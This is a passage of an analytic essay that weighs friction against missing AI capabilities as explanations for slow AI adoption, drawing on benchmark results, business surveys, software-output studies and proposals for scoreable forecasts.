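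In a December 2025 essay, Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give machines that ability. He now expects AI research to be automated first and the other abilities to follow. A reader had argued for this order in reply to the essay, suggesting that if human researchers would need another 5 to 15 years to solve continual learning, AI that sped up ordinary research might solve it in one to three, even if that AI could not itself learn on the job. Patel's new forecast is therefore consistent with his earlier view that missing abilities explain the delay, and it makes that view easier to test. If he is right about both, AI should spread through office work very quickly once the missing abilities arrive.

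### Why low use can't settle the question

Friction and missing abilities would both lead firms to use AI little, so low use is weak evidence for either explanation over the other. Suppose the observed level of use is 90 per cent likely under friction and 95 per cent likely under missing abilities. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and someone who began with even odds should end up only 51 per cent confident in missing abilities.

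A better test holds one of the two causes fixed. Amodei's example holds ability fixed by comparing how different customers adopt the same product. The reverse test holds friction fixed by comparing groups within one customer. Suppose a bank's lawyers and security staff have approved the same model for its programmers and its auditors. If the programmers use it all day and the auditors barely use it, bank-wide rules can't explain the difference.

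Patel's observation that AI has been most valuable in programming fits this pattern and is some evidence for missing abilities. But programmers may also like new software more than auditors do, and they can reverse most mistakes before a customer sees them, whereas an auditor who signs a false statement may face a lawsuit. Comparing two tasks done by the same people would reduce the effect of such differences. If auditors use AI to summarise contracts but not to judge whether a loan will be repaid, their habits and their employer's rules explain less of the difference in use.

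### Users with little friction

AI companies are useful test cases because they understand their own models and have few internal barriers to using them. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, is close to an ideal user. In *AI #149*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cherny as saying that he had made 259 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in thirty days and that Claude had written every line. Few people elsewhere worked this way at the time, and the contrast is good evidence that friction or habit was holding other programmers back.

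Cherny's figure concerns lines of code, so it is much weaker evidence that AI could do Cherny's job. Amodei told Patel that people confuse several milestones. A model that writes 90 per cent of the lines of code is a long way from one that does 90 per cent of a programmer's tasks, which include setting up computers and testing features. Even a model that did all of today's tasks would leave programmers with new work, such as directing it.

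OpenAI's figures on longer tasks are more informative. In September 2026 the company said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at, say, 80 per cent of all such tasks, they completed fewer than 40 per cent without help.

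Reluctant managers are an unlikely explanation at a company that wants to automate its own research. Some of the interventions may have been minor. A researcher might have changed her mind about what she wanted, for example, and she would have interrupted a human colleague for that too. Even so, the result favours missing abilities over friction as the explanation for work of this length. It agrees with METR's finding that AI mostly assists researchers at Anthropic.

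One-person firms and very small businesses also have few committees or compliance reviews to slow them down. Patel runs such a business, and in 2025 he rated the models five out of ten at simple, short language tasks for his podcast, despite much effort to improve them. Mowshowitz replied that a team could have done far better with more work, though he agreed it wasn't worth Patel's time. Because a small firm has nobody to spare for building tools, its failures are good evidence about what AI can do on its own but weaker evidence about what it could do with proper support.

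### Tests on whole pieces of work

Researchers can remove the institutional barriers by giving AI the work in a trial. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, did this with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals supplied tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a slide presentation, along with the files needed to do them. Other experts then compared the AI's version with a human's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in nearly half the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had reached about 71 per cent on the same measure.

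The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The projects had taken people almost 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's result as commissioned work, and the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of them.

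Neither test involved insurers, managers or colleagues who disliked AI, so friction can't explain why the scores were so far apart. Part of the gap comes from subject matter, since many freelance projects required video, drawings or three-dimensional models, which language models handled badly. The rest probably comes from the length and completeness of the freelance projects. In a GDPval task, the model receives its materials and has to make one well-defined product, while a freelancer has to make many pieces fit together and notice when a file is broken. The scores are for models of late 2025, so the 2.5 per cent is much too old to use as an estimate for the systems of late 2026. But it is strong evidence that AI that did well on selected professional tasks could complete very few whole projects at that time.

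Such tests need a fixed set of tasks. Cotra discusses a proposal to measure progress by the share of current issues that AI resolves on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Once AI can resolve one type of issue, people will use it for all issues of that type, leaving the ones it can't resolve. The share of remaining issues that AI can resolve might therefore stay low even while AI improves quickly.

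In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tests something closer to a whole job. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

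Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But the agents failed in the field AI companies are trying hardest to automate, and no employer or regulator was obstructing them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the hope that a superhuman programmer would also have developed planning skills useful in other fields. These agents were excellent engineers but didn't produce research the authors would accept, which is a small reason to doubt that hope.

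### Why reliability matters for unsupervised work

METR's time horizons help explain how a model can be impressive but hard to leave unsupervised. The usual figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR also publishes a stricter figure, for tasks completed 80 per cent of the time, which *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) uses to chart progress.

The two can be very far apart. In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. METR fits a curve in which success falls steadily as tasks get longer. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

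1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

The two estimates for Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would reach 95 per cent reliability only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less. This is a rough extrapolation, and a few badly designed short tasks could distort it, but it shows how quickly the length of task the model can handle shrinks as the required reliability rises.

A programmer who can test the result in half an hour gains a lot from an agent that succeeds at five-hour tasks half the time, but a firm that sends the agent's work straight to customers does not. People who judge AI by its best work and people who judge it by what they can safely delegate may therefore disagree about the same model without either being wrong.

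The gap may not last long. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that METR's 80 per cent horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, growing from 27 minutes to 4 hours and 49 minutes takes about 3.4 doublings, or a little over 14 months. If the trend holds, models should therefore reach 80 per cent reliability on a task roughly 14 months after they reach 50 per cent. For well-specified software tasks, low reliability could explain a delay of a year or two but not one of several decades. Messier jobs might take longer, and some need reliability far above 80 per cent.

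Narayanan wants researchers to measure reliability separately from capability. In his conversation with Cotra, he said he had seen no sign that more computing power could make agents reliable without new ideas. METR's later results count somewhat against this, at least for software, though developers improved their methods as well as adding computing power.

### One case: a small firm's accounts

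Accounting is a good case for comparing the two explanations because the work is mostly digital and someone can check the answers. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI agent could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. The agent would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and file the return. Two Anthropic researchers he had interviewed, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, expected agents to do this kind of task by the end of 2026.

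Suppose that few firms hand their accounts to AI. If friction is the reason, the agent is good enough, but owners fear fines and don't want to give it access to their bank and email. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who predicted that neither taxpayers nor governments would accept AI tax returns, given the penalties for mistakes. Mowshowitz thought this held AI to an unrealistic standard, since the accountants at his own prestigious firm once left out his city tax.

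On the missing-ability explanation, the agent handles ordinary transactions well but doesn't notice that an invoice is missing. It may also need the same correction every month, because it never learns that this client's restaurant bills are for staff training. An agent that classifies 500 transactions a month with 99 per cent accuracy gets five wrong. A person has to check all 500 if the agent can't tell which ones are wrong, but only 20 if it can pick out 20 doubtful ones that include all five errors. Knowing when to ask for help could therefore be more useful than slightly higher accuracy.

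A trial could use a firm's complete records from a past year for which auditors have already established the correct accounts. An agent and a human accountant would each prepare the tax return, and both could email the owner with questions. Nobody would file either return, so liability and permission wouldn't matter. If the agent made as few serious errors as the accountant and took no more of the owner's time, friction would be the better explanation of low use. If it did clearly worse, it would lack something the job requires. To test continual learning, researchers could release the records one month at a time and correct both the agent's and the accountant's work after each month. A good accountant would make fewer mistakes by December than in January. An agent that made just as many would have the weakness Patel describes.

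Events outside the trial could also provide evidence. If an insurer began to cover AI-prepared returns on the same terms as human ones, and use rose sharply without any change in the models, friction must have been important. Missing abilities must have been important if use rose similarly after a better model came out while the rules stayed the same. But if both obstacles were strong, removing only one would change very little, so someone who saw use stay flat after the insurer's offer might wrongly conclude that friction had never mattered. The trial avoids this problem because it measures the agent's ability whether or not anyone is allowed to use it yet.

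## What adoption, output and employment figures show so far

About a quarter of American firms were using AI in October 2026, up from about a sixth in November 2025, though most evidence suggests they use it lightly. Programmers write far more code with it but release only somewhat more software, and only a minority of firms report that it has raised profits or changed staff numbers. Most of these figures are consistent with every explanation of AI's small effects, but a few, mainly from software development, help distinguish between them.

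### How many firms use AI

The best American figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks. Only about a tenth reply, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) still draws on about 117,000 responses. With that many responses, random error is small, but the figures could overstate adoption if firms that use AI are more likely than others to answer.

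Since November 2025 the Bureau has asked businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied, shows the share answering yes rising from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 21.8 per cent in late July 2026 and 24.6 per cent in early October.

Before that, the Bureau had asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". About 12 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025, and about 30 per cent said yes to the broader question by February 2026. Most of that jump probably came from the change in wording, so joining the two series would overstate how fast AI use grew. The old series could also understate growth. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of it that appeared to show AI use falling among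 large firms, but on the broader question their use has since climbed to 40.7 per cent.

The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". In the next results, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, and the share who did not know rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* points out that nobody has established the cause. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent, although this would also happen if the new name mostly confused firms that don't use AI. The dip is therefore poor evidence that adoption has stalled. The following reading was 25.0 per cent.

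Other surveys give very different adoption rates because they reach different firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs found a rate of 86 per cent among graduates of its training programme for small businesses (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026), but people who sign up for such a programme are probably unusually keen to try new tools. The safest way to judge how fast AI is spreading is to compare results from the same survey, with the same question wording, over time.

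The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that 20 per cent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52 per cent of those with 250 or more. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports that smaller firms face problems with finance, skills, unclear legal requirements and older computer systems. But size alone could produce much of the gap. If each employee had a 1 per cent chance of using AI in a given fortnight, independently of colleagues, about 10 per cent of ten-person firms would count as users, compared with 92 per cent of 250-person firms. So large firms can lead in these surveys even if start-ups adopt AI sooner and more thoroughly, as Dario Amodei says they do.

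### How much they use it

Under the Bureau's question, a firm counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot for help once in two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* partly corrects for this by weighting firms by their number of employees, which raises the share from 18 to 32 per cent for November 2025 to January 2026. The weighted figure still counts everyone at a firm that uses AI, including employees who never use it.

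Surveys of workers avoid that problem. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) shows that 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, up from 33 per cent in August 2024. The November figure is higher than the 32 per cent of workers whose employers reported any use. The surveys differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap fits AI Futures' point that many people use AI at work without their employer's involvement.

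Time spent using AI is a better measure of depth of use. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. In Goldman's survey, 18 per cent of the businesses that used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. We would expect this pattern whether diffusion is slow or AI still lacks necessary capabilities.

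Cost and access can't fully explain why some people don't use generative AI. By 2025, 87 per cent of people aged 55 to 74 in OECD countries used the internet, but only 14 per cent used generative AI, compared with 68 per cent of those aged 16 to 24. Among older adults, 43 per cent saw no need for it, while far fewer cited a lack of skills. Those who saw no need may be right, or they may not know what it can do.

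### When half of firms might use AI

If the share of firms using AI, p, follows a logistic curve, its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by the same amount every year and reach zero when half of firms use AI.

If the share of American firms using AI was 18 per cent in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026, its log-odds rose from −1.52 to −1.27, or about 0.38 a year. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI by late 2029, because the log-odds would take another 3.4 years to reach zero, which corresponds to a 50 per cent share.

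Ten more weeks of data bring the projected date for adoption by half of firms forward by about a year, to the end of 2028. The share rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November to 24.6 per cent early the following October, an increase in log-odds of 0.50 a year. The projected date also depends on the starting point. The share fell from 18.9 per cent in late January to 17.5 per cent two weeks later, probably by chance. A log-odds line through the October reading reaches half in January 2029 if it starts from the January reading, and in June 2028 if it starts from the February one.

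The calculation also assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. If only 60 per cent ever find a use for it, the November and October readings imply that half of all firms will be using it around the end of 2029. If the limit is 45 per cent, adoption will never reach half. Two readings aren't enough to determine the limit, or even whether the curve is logistic, because a logistic curve can be drawn through any two points. Even a correct date would be weak evidence of economic effects, since those firms might use AI for only an hour a week.

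Firms' own plans are a simpler guide to AI adoption over the next six months. In late 2025 just over 20 per cent of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's summary of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Firms' forecasts were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share of users to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14 per cent.

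### What customers spend on AI

Available reports show AI companies' revenue growing rapidly until at least the end of summer 2026. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios put it near $70 billion at the end of September. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In November, Robin Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that AI companies' revenue from customers had plateaued, far below the level that could justify their spending, but he gave no figures.

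Nobody has audited these figures, and both Reuters and Axios relied on unnamed sources, only one in Reuters' case. Companies usually annualise revenue by multiplying a recent month by twelve, so one unusually good month can inflate the result. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two reports may have counted different things. But even without the Axios figure, OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled in the first eight months of 2026, so Hanson's claim looks wrong for the period up to August. Revenue could have levelled off in the autumn, but he offered no evidence that it had.

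His claim about spending is better supported. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. That is more than five times the highest reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The comparison overstates the gap, because data centres last for years and serve many other customers, but current revenue doesn't cover the investment.

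Rising revenue shows that customers value AI, or expect to, but not how much more they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one software company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold over the same period.

### A company that doubled its output

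The company is a good place to look for large gains. It is mid-sized, sells software to other businesses and lets its engineers use AI coding tools without a spending limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. He and colleagues obtained the company's records on 802 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2026.

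The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, increased 2.31-fold.

AI may not have caused all of this, because other things also changed at the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate an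 effect that grows with use. The gain is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers probably did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also added more features and bug fixes, rather than mainly routine changes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. These figures do not measure how useful the added code was.

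Reviewing became the bottleneck, because the number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work and covered 84 per cent of requests by the end. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, but some faults take longer to appear.

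This is the kind of reorganisation that Narayanan expects to be slow. Adopting AI also raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Electric motors similarly helped most where owners could design a factory around them. Both results favour the slow-diffusion view over the idea that a capable tool brings its full benefit at once. But the company reached its target and changed how it reviewed code in ten months, which is evidence against a delay of decades in software firms. The researchers consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry, since few companies are as enthusiastic about AI or spend as freely on it.

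### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of such gains reaches finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI privately.

The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete an assigned task alone. The table gives the percentage increase due to each tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version of a program that others can use.

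| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 51 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Interactive agents | 741 | 187 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| Autonomous agents | 658 | 52 | 34 | 72 | 14 | not estimated |

The gains from the three tools add up to about 180 per cent for commits and 30 per cent for releases. This widely quoted comparison is slightly unfair, because the commit figure includes autonomous agents, which can't contribute to the release figure. Without them, commits rise by 145 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, which is still a very large gap.

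Much of the increase in lines of code does not carry over to commits. Some of it may not reflect more work done, since AI tends to write longer code than a person would for the same purpose. The further shrinkage after commits is harder to dismiss, because people still have to review changes, decide which belong together and judge when a program is ready for users. Writing code faster therefore speeds up only part of the job.

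Demirer and colleagues fit a simple model to the autocomplete results. Each stage combines work from the stage before with human effort, and the best fit implies that neither can easily replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). In the standard form of such a model, if the previous stage's output is multiplied by g and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

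(0.75 × g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete raised lines of code 3.28 times. For that increase, the formula gives about 1.54 times as many files, 1.30 times as many commits and, three stages later, 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured increase of 10 per cent. In this model, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Interactive agents raised releases by 20 per cent, which suggests that they help with later stages as well as with writing code. Better AI could therefore remove more of the bottleneck, so the elasticity is not a permanent limit.

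These percentages overstate the increase in total code because they are averages of individual gains. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined commits rise by only 11 per cent. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active. The release figures cover only people who had published releases before adopting, and the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied some of the data, but it had no obvious reason to want the small gain in releases.

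Even so, more software is reaching the public. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before AI agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, and new Google Play apps recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. People who believe AI is superintelligent in programming would expect such an increase.

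But people did not use apps more overall. Together, the iPhone apps released in a given month drew about as many ratings in their first three months as earlier groups had. Android downloads were also flat, and Chrome downloads kept falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the extra apps did not give people better choices. If monthly releases doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number of apps that found a modest audience would have risen from 10,500 to 14,000. The flat totals make a boom in useful consumer software unlikely so far, but they don't show whether the new apps are poor or whether people have trouble finding the good ones.

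### Better models or more practice

The two studies disagree about why the gains grew over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers who had used AI for three months produced about 1.5 times as much as before, and those who had used it for nine months about twice as much. People could have been learning to use the tools, as the slow-diffusion view predicts, but the tools were also improving, and the researchers could not separate the two causes. When they tested for a jump in output in August 2025, a month without a new model, they found one as large as the jumps after model releases.

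Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, so everyone in the group had the same amount of experience at each date. Their gain in output declined and then held steady under two earlier versions of the tool's underlying model, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete showed no such rise, and the model behind autocomplete hardly changed during the study. This favours the missing-capability reading, because experienced users produced much more once the model improved. However, the evidence covers only one group and one release, and early adopters face the least friction.

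Estimates of how much AI helps programmers also depend on the date and the measure. METR ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer with AI. When it tried again, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because the developers who gained most were the most likely to stay away. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6 per cent. Even if a company is right that AI writes most of its code, its output may therefore have risen only slightly.

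### Profits and jobs

In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37 per cent of respondents reported that AI had improved their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, the same share as a year earlier. Yet 40 per cent of respondents at firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent, according to Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, which summarises the survey. The share reporting improved earnings could stay flat even if firms that had already gained from AI were gaining more, and respondents may be guessing about the cause of their profits. Like the light use of AI, the flat share fits both the slow-diffusion view and the missing-capability reading.

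Effects on employment are harder to find. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. In Goldman's survey of small businesses, 84 per cent of AI users said it had not changed their workforce, 6 per cent had cut jobs because of it and 5 per cent had added jobs.

Young workers are the main possible exception. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated their "Canaries" study of American employment. They found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Some of this gap could come from faster hiring in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these workers lost their jobs.

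Remote work might explain the gap instead. Jobs that AI can help with can often be done from home, and employers may have become less willing to train beginners who rarely meet experienced colleagues. If young workers had lost as much ground in AI-exposed jobs that must be done on site as in those that can be done remotely, remote work would be a poor explanation.

If AI did cause the gap, it has affected some people's careers within four years of ChatGPT's release. That would be evidence against the slow-diffusion view that little will happen for decades, but weaker evidence against Narayanan's version, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without reorganising anything else.

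It may also be too early for larger effects. Hanson argues that programmers' total wages should already have risen if AI had made them much more productive. A reader replied on Overcoming Bias that many software engineers had seen the value of coding agents clearly for only about a year. The savvier executives, the reader added, had been adapting for perhaps half that time, so those executives had not yet been through an annual review or a round of hiring plans. This is a good reason to expect wages to lag behind output at established firms, but it will be a weaker one by the end of 2027.

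### Why national productivity can't settle it yet

Noah Smith described productivity growth as decent but unremarkable on Noahpinion in July 2026, and it would probably look much the same whichever view was right. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent over three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. National productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year because of recessions, energy prices and data revisions. Early spending on reorganisation can also depress measured output before any gains appear, according to *AI anxiety* in Faster, Please!. Even if the executives are exactly right, economists may need several more years of data to distinguish AI's contribution from ordinary variation.

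## What would count as a fair test of each view

Figures on adoption and productivity have settled little, partly because people on each side have rarely said in advance which figures would prove them wrong. To score a prediction, we need a date, a measurable outcome, a probability, and a named judge who decides what happened. "AI will transform medicine" has none of these. A forecaster could supply all four by saying, "There is a 30 per cent chance that the US Food and Drug Administration will count more than 100 new drug approvals in 2030."

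Many thoughtful forecasts have only some of the features of a fair test. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists signs the public would see if AGI were a few years away, such as AI agents that people trust with tasks lasting several hours. It gives dates for these signs, with major progress due on many of them in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. But one sign is a new model that "consistently wows people", which no one could judge without first deciding which people and how often.

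Narayanan thinks questions precise enough to score this way are often too narrow. In the conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, he says he would rather test whole worldviews by choosing a set of indicators and letting people judge which worldview fits them best. He is right that no single question could capture his claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. But judges who decide what matters after seeing the results can make almost any view fit. A reasonable compromise is to publish a set of narrow questions and their weights beforehand, and to have a panel that both sides accept judge the outcomes nobody can measure directly.

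### Two vague claims, rewritten

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, shortens this to "Over decades." The essay describes what they see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. One scoreable version of the claim would be:

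*Will American labour productivity grow by an average of at least 3.5 per cent a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures on 30 June 2031?*

Productivity has recently grown by about 2 per cent a year, so someone who expects decades of delay should give a large near-term rise in that rate a low probability, perhaps 5 per cent. If the rise didn't happen, that would be evidence against fast change, but it wouldn't show that large effects were still coming. To test that, we would have to check for the same rise in the 2040s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes "economic skeptics" as people who expect transformation in the 2040s or later, whatever they think about the technology. They should give a rise in the 2040s a much higher probability than someone who thinks AI will never matter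 much.

Narayanan and Kapoor might not accept such questions. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them to describe 2027, they said it would be much like 2025. They declined to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think such forecasting makes sense only within the other side's worldview. They also concede in *AI as Normal Technology* that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". That description fits its core claim, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it. Their claim that diffusion will take decades could turn out to be false, so a fair test should score that claim.

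Noah Smith's statement that superintelligence is "certainly here" has a similar problem. If the word means human-level skill with a computer's speed and memory, it describes existing models and predicts nothing. A version about one field could be:

*Suppose the International Mathematical Union chooses 50 open problems and publishes them on 1 January 2028. An AI system and five teams of specialists without AI then have a year to solve them. Will the AI system solve more than twice as many as the best team, according to the Union's referees?*

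Someone who believes AI is already superintelligent in mathematics should give it at least a 90 per cent chance of outperforming human teams on a set of problems fixed in advance. Fixing the problems in advance means the AI's failures count as much as its successes, and the human teams provide a comparison that most announcements of AI results lack. If the AI did outperform them, that would still be no evidence about law or medicine.

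### Scoring a probability

One outcome can't show that a forecast of 70 per cent was wrong, but a record of many forecasts can. We can score that record by averaging the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Suppose one forecaster gives 90 per cent to each of four events, another gives 70 per cent, and three of the four happen. The first scores (3 × 0.1² + 0.9²)/4 = 0.21, and the second scores (3 × 0.3² + 0.7²)/4 = 0.19. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster does slightly better. If all four events happen, the first does much better, scoring 0.01 against 0.09. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, so a forecaster with any useful knowledge should score lower than that.

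Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence can expect worse Brier scores, on which lower is better. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says it is certain can expect a score of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for one who says 70 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events. Brier scores can make "meaningfully" precise. A test could count the prediction as false if an AI system's average score is at least 0.02 lower than a human team's over 300 questions that resolve by the end of 2029. If such teams are already within 0.01 of the irreducible error, no AI system could achieve that margin.

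### How far one observation should move us

An observation favours a view only if it was more likely under that view than under its rival. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely, and we multiply our starting odds by it to get our updated odds. The probabilities in the next three paragraphs are invented.

Suppose people who hold the slow-diffusion view gave a 95 per cent chance that American output would grow by between 1 and 4 per cent in 2026, and people who think AI is superintelligent in some domains gave 90 per cent, because solving a conjecture adds almost nothing to GDP. If growth falls in that range, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06 in favour of slow diffusion, which would barely move someone who started at even odds. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore shouldn't count as a victory for either view.

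Suppose an insurer starts to cover AI-prepared tax returns while the models stay the same. We might give a 60 per cent chance that use doubles within a year if friction is the main obstacle, but only 20 per cent if the AI lacks abilities the job needs. If we considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand, a doubling would raise our confidence in friction to 75 per cent, because it is three times as likely under that explanation. If use didn't double, our confidence in friction would fall to 33 per cent, because that result is half as likely under friction (40 per cent against 80 per cent).

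People can agree on the likelihood ratio and still disagree afterwards if they started with different levels of confidence. Someone who began 10 per cent confident in friction would be 25 per cent confident after use doubled, and would still think missing abilities the more likely explanation.

### Forecasting capability and effect separately

AI has a visible effect only when a system is capable and people put it to use. Someone who forecasts only the effect may be right because two errors cancelled out, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve and overestimating how fast firms will adopt it.

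In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, forecasts AI's capability and its diffusion separately. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027. He defines the diffusion gap as the time from then until AI does half of those jobs, and gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it is under ten. A bet on whether office employment will collapse by the end of 2027 would therefore not test his view, because he hasn't predicted that it will.

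If the two forecasts are independent, there is about a 6 per cent chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and does half of knowledge work within the next three years. But they may not be independent, because an AI good enough to count as AGI so early might also be unusually good at fitting itself into firms. If early arrival raised the chance of adoption that fast to 50 per cent, the chance of both would double to 12.5 per cent. A complete forecast therefore needs a probability for each level of capability and a probability of the effect given that level.

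### What forecasters expect if AI advances quickly

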